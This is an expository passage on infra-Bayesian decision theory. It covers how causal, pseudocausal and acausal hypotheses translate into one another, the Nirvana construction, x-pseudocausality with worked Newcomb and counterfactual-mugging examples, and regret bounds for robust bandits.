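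In the dynamic version, if the agent's action agrees with the destiny, the next observation is the one in the destiny. Otherwise, the result is ⊥. Murphy won't choose a destiny that leads to enough contradictions, so the agent affects the world by contradicting bad destinies. Appel compares this to the slogan "decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent", which is also the main inspiration for *Coherent Care*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory.

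### Causal hypotheses: deterministic environments

For causal belief functions, a state is a deterministic environment, which specifies one observation after every possible history and action. Probability distributions over these environments represent random events such as coin tosses. The environment responds to every possible action, so no action leads to a contradiction and ⊥ isn't needed.

This gives another way to test whether a belief function is causal. For each policy, we find all the beliefs about environments that would produce results the belief function allows for that policy. We keep only the beliefs that work for every policy, then compute the results each policy would get under them. The belief function is causal if these results match it exactly.

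Counterfactual mugging fails this test for the same reason it failed the earlier one. A deterministic environment has only one response to tails, so no probability distribution over environments can work for both an agent that pays and one that refuses.

All three kinds of state consist of the agent's observations and actions. Appel wants to extend the results to states described by physical laws, where the agent is one part of the world and could die or lose its memory. The 2021 theorems assume an immortal agent that remembers everything, so they don't cover this case.

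### What a step-by-step model can represent

Two further theorems apply to infra-POMDPs with any kind of hidden state. If the rules meet technical conditions that let us apply them forever, the resulting belief function is pseudocausal, apart from a possible rescaling of utilities. In a model of this kind, the agent's policy affects what happens only through its actions.

This explains the limits of Gelb's model, which also proceeds step by step and responds only to actions. The full-box version fails the 2021 pseudocausal condition, whether the predictor is perfect or has a 1% error rate, so no infra-POMDP with a finite reward can exactly reproduce a single play of either game, whatever its hidden states.

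Acausal hypotheses also have a dynamic version, but it requires updating the starting state on the agent's whole policy before play begins. After that, the destiny unfolds as usual. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only models without this update, where the policy supplies actions one at a time.

The other theorem is that an infra-POMDP's belief function is causal if its rules always return a set of ordinary probability distributions, with no missing weight and no guaranteed utility. So in a pseudocausal model that isn't causal, some action must lead to something other than a set of ordinary distributions, such as ⊥.

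Hidden states may also matter more in infra-POMDPs than in ordinary probability theory. Normally, we can replace any model with hidden states by a rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the visible history and the latest action. Appel reported preliminary, unpublished results suggesting that this fails for infra-POMDPs. Even if the rules return only sets of ordinary distributions, hidden states seem to allow some patterns of observations that no rule based on the visible history can reproduce.

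## What the translations between the classes preserve and what they lose

The table below lists the problems so far. "Works" means that, with a reward for contradictions, every policy's worst case equals its true value. The class given for each problem is the narrowest that fits under the 2020 definitions.

| Problem | Encoding | Class | Infinite reward | Finite reward, one play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
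| Newcomb, closed box | True payout for each action | Causal | Works, but unnecessary | Works, but unnecessary |
| Newcomb, closed box | Box full or empty regardless of the action | Causal | Not used; the agent two-boxes | Not used; the agent two-boxes |
| Counterfactual mugging, fair coin | True outcome for each policy | Pseudocausal | Works | Works |
| XOR blackmail | True outcome for each policy | Pseudocausal | Works | Works |
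| Transparent boxes, empty-box version | True outcomes plus harmless wrong guesses | Pseudocausal | Works | Works |
| Transparent boxes, full-box version, 1% errors | True outcome for each policy | Pseudocausal | Works | Fails |
| Transparent boxes, full-box version, perfect predictor | True outcome for each policy | Acausal | Works only with infinitesimal probabilities | Fails |
| Cosmic rays | Rare rays, with the intention as the choice | Causal | Works, but unnecessary | Works, but unnecessary |

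Each claim that something "works" depends on a translation between two descriptions of the same problem. We can find out what a translation loses by translating a hypothesis and then translating it back.

### Adding and removing Nirvana

By Theorem 3.1, if we add Nirvana to a pseudocausal hypothesis and then delete every possibility that contains it, we get the original hypothesis back. Theorem 3.2 gives the same result for acausal hypotheses, using infinitesimal probabilities.

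The opposite round trip, deleting Nirvana and then adding it back, can produce a larger set of environments than the original. For example, counterfactual mugging can be represented by two hard-coded environments, EXPECT-PAY and EXPECT-REFUSE, with an infinite reward for contradicting the guess. Deleting Nirvana leaves one true outcome for each policy. Adding it back restores both environments but also creates new ones, including one where tails brings $10,000 and heads leads to Nirvana whether or not the agent pays.

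The new environment makes no difference to the agent, because Murphy never picks a possibility with a chance of infinite reward. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 4 makes this precise. For any two hypotheses Θ and Θ′, these statements are equivalent:

- Every policy has the same worst-case value under Θ as under Θ′, for every utility function.
- Θ and Θ′ are identical once we delete everything that contains Nirvana.

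The second statement implies the first because Murphy chooses only among possibilities without Nirvana. For the converse, suppose one hypothesis allows a Nirvana-free a-measure that the other lacks. The sets are closed and convex, and they already contain the a-measures added by upper completion, which can't lower the worst case. Some utility function therefore gives the extra a-measure a lower value than anything in the other set, so the two hypotheses have different worst-case values for that function.

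The proposition requires agreement for *every* utility function. In XOR blackmail, for example, the belief functions with and without the results of wrong predictions are different hypotheses, even though a homeowner would act the same under either.

If the reward for Nirvana is finite, we can't simply delete Nirvana, because Murphy sometimes accepts it. When the mugger's coin lands heads only 10% of the time, Murphy guesses wrongly and accepts a 10% chance of a contradiction. We therefore have to convert the weight on Nirvana into guaranteed utility. Kosoy and Appel remarked in 2020 that the translation then becomes an *isomorphism*, a one-to-one correspondence that loses nothing in either direction. They compared this to their practice of filling each set with every a-measure that leaves the worst cases unchanged. Without a convention like this, two causal hypotheses could differ only in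 such a-measures and still translate to the same pseudocausal hypothesis.

### Finite stretches and complete policies

Kosoy and Appel's Isomorphism Theorem extends Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 from stubs to complete policies. If a hypothesis defined on stubs meets the appropriate conditions, it determines a version defined on complete policies, and vice versa. Both versions belong to the same class.

To go from stubs to a complete policy, we keep every a-measure whose projection onto each stub of that policy is in the stub's set. To go from complete policies to a stub, we project the a-measures of all the complete policies that extend the stub, then add their mixtures and limits.

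For example, suppose a hypothesis says that a light is green now and will turn red some day, but sets no deadline. The light may still be green after any finite number of days, so the theorem's construction adds the history in which it stays green for ever. The agent therefore can't express the belief that the light will eventually turn red unless that belief includes a deadline. Adding this history doesn't change any worst case, because the theory uses continuous utility functions, so the utility of "green for ever" is the limit of the utilities of histories in which the light turns red later and later.

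The theorem also needs the condition that very late changes of policy have little effect now. Kosoy and Appel measure the distance between two policies as γ^t, where t is the first time they act differently and γ is between 0 and 1. A small change in the policy must produce a small change in its set of possibilities. Two sets are close if each a-measure in one has a close neighbour in the other. (The comparison leaves out Nirvana and the largest padding, which would otherwise make the distances infinite.)

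The condition holds for the predictor that fills today's box only if the agent will one-box for the next 100 days. If the agent changes its policy on day 1,000,000, the boxes can first change on about day 999,900. With γ = 0.99, the distance between outcomes is at most about 0.99^−100, or 2.7, times the distance between policies, however late the change is.

It fails for the predictor that requires one-boxing forever, but a predictor can look at the whole future if it gives distant days little weight. For example, the probability that it fills today's box could drop by 1/2^k if the agent will two-box on the k-th day from now. Two-boxing 50 days from now would then lower today's probability by less than one quadrillionth.

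To build an acausal hypothesis from scratch, we only have to check this condition and three others. Every policy must have at least one possibility, the weights and guaranteed utilities that matter must have a common bound, and the best and worst values must differ so that we can rescale them. Kosoy and Appel's standard construction supplies the remaining conditions. It changes worst-case values only by one common shift and scale, so policies keep their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between their values.

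### Replacing a contradiction with a state

Appel's 2021 version turns a pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one more directly. An action that departs from the destiny leads to an ordinary state called Nirvana instead of the contradiction ⊥. The agent can never leave Nirvana, and every history that reaches it has a utility of 1. Nirvana can also arrive early in this model, but Murphy has no reason to choose this.

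By Appel's Theorem 7, the new belief function is causal and every policy keeps exactly its old value. We can apply the translation to the step-by-step model, the belief function, or the set of deterministic environments, and the results agree.

One drawback is that utility is no longer continuous. A history that reaches Nirvana on day n has utility 1 for every n, but as n grows, these histories approach one that never reaches Nirvana and may have utility 0. Appel wanted to replace the fixed utility of 1 with a reward of 1 at every step after Nirvana arrives, which would suit a learning agent that discounts later rewards. The 2021 post leaves this for future work, since predictions could concern ever more distant actions, and the rewards after Nirvana could then be discounted too heavily to matter.

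### Forgetting the policy

Going from acausal to pseudocausal loses more. An acausal state contains a policy and a destiny, and the translation simply discards the policy. Predictors may then make any mistake they like. For a policy π′, the new worst-case value is:

min over all π, and over (m, b) in Θ(π), of [ m(U on histories π′ can produce) + m(histories π′ cannot produce) + b ]

Here π is what the predictor expects and π′ is what the agent does. The minimum includes the correct guess, π = π′, so the translation can lower a policy's value but never raise it. By Appel's Theorem 8, the result is always pseudocausal. But Appel calls the translation only "semifaithful", because the values can change. In the full-box version with a perfect predictor, the policy of one-boxing only if the box is full drops in value from $1 million to $1,000.

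To find out when the values survive, Appel defines *x-pseudocausality*, where x is greater than 0 and at most 1. If each policy's set contains only ordinary probability distributions, the condition is that, for all policies π and π′ and every distribution μ in Θ(π):

μ(histories π′ cannot produce) ≥ x × (distance from μ to the nearest distribution in Θ(π′))

The left side is the agent's chance of exposing a wrong guess. The distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event, so the right side measures how much the wrong guess changes what happens. If the condition holds and all real utilities lie between 0 and x, the translation preserves every policy's value.

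In other words, a contradiction must be worth enough compared with real outcomes. If x is 0.01, for example, it is enough for the gap between the worst outcome and a contradiction to be 100 times the gap between the worst and best real outcomes. Applying the condition to the earlier problems, with one true outcome for each policy, gives:

| Problem | Largest x | Reward that suffices for every utility function with the same range | Reward needed if the agent cares about money |
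|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging, fair coin | 0.5 | $20,100 | $9,900 |
| Counterfactual mugging, 10% heads | 0.1 | $100,900 | $89,900 |
| XOR blackmail | 0.01 | $99,000,000 | $0 |
| Full-box version, 1% errors | 0.01 | $100,100,000 | $100,000,000 |
| Full-box version, perfect predictor | None | None | None |

The two reward columns are almost equal for the noisy boxes and far apart for XOR blackmail, where a wrong guess doesn't harm the homeowner. The condition is therefore sufficient but not always necessary. The empty-box version fails it for every x if we include only the true outcomes, but the translation still preserves its money values.

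A small chance of exposing a wrong guess is enough if the guess has little effect. Suppose the mugger's coin lands heads 1% of the time, and on tails his guess matters only 1% of the time and otherwise he pays nothing. The chance of exposing a wrong guess is 0.01, and the distance between the payer's and refuser's distributions is 0.0199. The largest x is then about 0.5, the same as with a fair coin and a guess that always matters.

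### Combining hypotheses

An agent that starts with several hypotheses has to mix them into a prior. This works for pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses, and a mixture of pseudocausal hypotheses is pseudocausal. (If another policy can produce every history in a mixed a-measure, it can produce every history in each ingredient. Each ingredient is therefore available to that policy, and so is the mixture.)

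To mix causal hypotheses, the agent has to remove infinite Nirvana first and restore it afterwards, because mixing them directly can break one of the conditions that every hypothesis must meet. By Proposition 4, removing Nirvana doesn't affect the agent's choices.

The mixing also has to be done for complete policies first. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two versions of counterfactual mugging, with prizes of $10,000 and $20,000. On tails, an agent that would pay on heads receives the prize in both versions, and one that would refuse receives nothing in either. A partial policy that doesn't specify the reply to heads allows both results in each version, so mixing the versions for partial policies could combine the $10,000 prize from one with no prize from the other. The two perfect predictors would then disagree about the same agent.

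### What the agent must remember about itself

Updating keeps a hypothesis in its class, and updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once. Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 5 also establishes dynamic consistency, which we have used since discussing counterfactual mugging. These results assume that the agent knows what it would have done in the situations it has since ruled out.

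The coin game from the beginning shows why. The agent's best plan is always to say "tails", which has a worst case of 0.5. Suppose the coin lands heads, but the agent mistakenly thinks it would have said "heads" if the coin had landed tails. It then carries over b = 0 from COPY and b = 0.25 from REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" appears to have a worst case of 0.25, and saying "tails" a worst case of 0, so the agent says "heads". Its actual policy is then to match the coin, which has a worst case of 0.25, so the mistake about the branch that didn't happen has halved its guarantee.

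Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that real agents don't know their whole policy in this way and treat the requirement as a theoretical ideal.

When the agent holds several hypotheses, an update also changes their weights. A Bayesian multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the observation. The infra-Bayesian rule instead uses the difference between two worst-case values, one calculated with utility set to 1 everywhere after the observation and the other with it set to 0. In the coin game, for an agent that would say "tails" on seeing tails, these values are 0.75 and 0.25, so the difference is 0.5, which is also the probability of heads.

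### Can the agent learn the hypothesis?

The translations assume that the agent already has a suitable hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel define the *regret* of a policy under Θ as the difference between the best worst-case value any policy can get and the value this one gets:

R(π, Θ, U) = max over π\* of E_Θ(π\*)(U) − E_Θ(π)(U)

A collection of hypotheses is *learnable* if we can choose a policy for each discount factor γ so that the regret under every hypothesis in the collection goes to zero as γ approaches 1. When γ is close to 1, an agent following these policies does almost as well as if it had known from the start which hypothesis to use.

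Some collections of hypotheses aren't learnable. Suppose a predictor sees the agent's first choice and then permanently fills its future boxes, under one hypothesis only if the agent one-boxed and under another only if it two-boxed. Whichever choice the agent makes on the first day, it loses almost everything under one of the hypotheses and cannot recover.

Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 12 is that an agent will learn a learnable collection of hypotheses if it does as well as possible under a prior that gives every hypothesis in the collection some weight. The proof is simple for finitely many hypotheses. Because the collection is learnable, some family of policies has regrets that all go to zero, so its weighted average regret does too. The agent's policy has the lowest possible average regret, so its average also goes to zero. No regret can be negative, so each of the agent's regrets must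 go to zero.

This doesn't establish which collections are learnable, or how quickly. Later work answers part of this question for *bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on regret for a worst-case version. Each hypothesis assigns every arm a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary may choose a different member of the set in each round. The learner tries to match the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees.

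For a large class of these problems, total regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) also considers problems with changing states. In one of its examples, a hypothesis guarantees only a minimum expected value for the sum of a recommended action's reward and an amount that depends on the next state.

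A good learner may still need too much computation. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a special case in which the arms and outcomes are points in balls and unknown linear equations restrict each arm's average outcome. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the number of rounds T, and regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't need to discover every possibility the equations allow, because possibilities the adversary never uses do it no harm. But several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so they have no efficient algorithm unless P = NP.

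These bandit hypotheses are causal, since the possible outcomes depend only on the arm. They include the closed-box Newcomb's problem if each action is an arm. They can also include the full-box version with a perfect predictor if each of the four *policies* is an arm. A learner could try each policy for a few games, see what each earns, and settle on one that earns $1 million. This requires the predictor to respond only to the policy for the current game, and it means not learning about actions separately.

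No experiment has yet tested whether an infra-Bayesian program can learn about a predictor. The program by Aryal and colleagues had nothing to learn in Newcomb's problem, but it did learn in a different game, which had no predictor and in which it chose between two arms. One arm gave a reward more often, but in "risky" worlds that arm could also give a penalty of 1,000. The program assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm gave a reward more often, but none to whether the world was risky.

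When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent that knew this proportion. A Bayesian agent that expected only 1% to be risky had a median regret of 609.6. When only 1% were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the right prior. Leaving out the probability protected the agent from a bad prior, but it led to more regret than a good prior did when few worlds were risky.

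### The cost of hard-coding

Even when the right hypothesis is known, writing it as a set of environments can take an enormous amount of space. Suppose the agent has two actions and sees one of two observations after each. A policy must specify an action after every possible sequence of observations. Ten steps gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such sequences, so there are 2^1023 policies, or about 9 × 10^307. Hard-coding every policy would require an environment for each.

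The number is 128 for three steps and over two billion for five. Treating each policy as a bandit arm has the same problem. Kosoy and Pathak point out that when a learner competes with the best policy in a class and makes no assumptions about rewards, its regret grows as the square root of the number of policies. A guarantee that grows this way is useless for a very large class.

Destinies, which are complete histories of actions and observations, take less space because the ten-step game has only 4^10, or about a million, of them. But if the predictor responds differently to every policy, the agent may still need a separate distribution over destinies for each policy.

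The translation needs fewer guesses if the predictor looks at only part of the policy. In a ten-step game where the predictor looks at a single reply, two guesses are enough, because the agent can contradict a guess only by giving the other reply. The translation theorems prove that a suitable set of environments exists, but they don't provide a short description of it or a fast way to find the best policy.

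### Agents that forget

The translations also assume perfect memory, so they don't cover the absent-minded driver problem, in which the driver can't tell two junctions apart. In the infra-Bayesian framework, the history at the second junction includes the decision to drive past the first, so a policy can assign different actions to the two junctions, which the driver can't do.

We could allow only policies that do the same thing at both junctions, with "toss a coin" as one of the actions. But the theorems range over all policies, and their proofs extend partial policies one situation at a time. If two situations must always share an action, we can't extend the policy at one and leave the other open.
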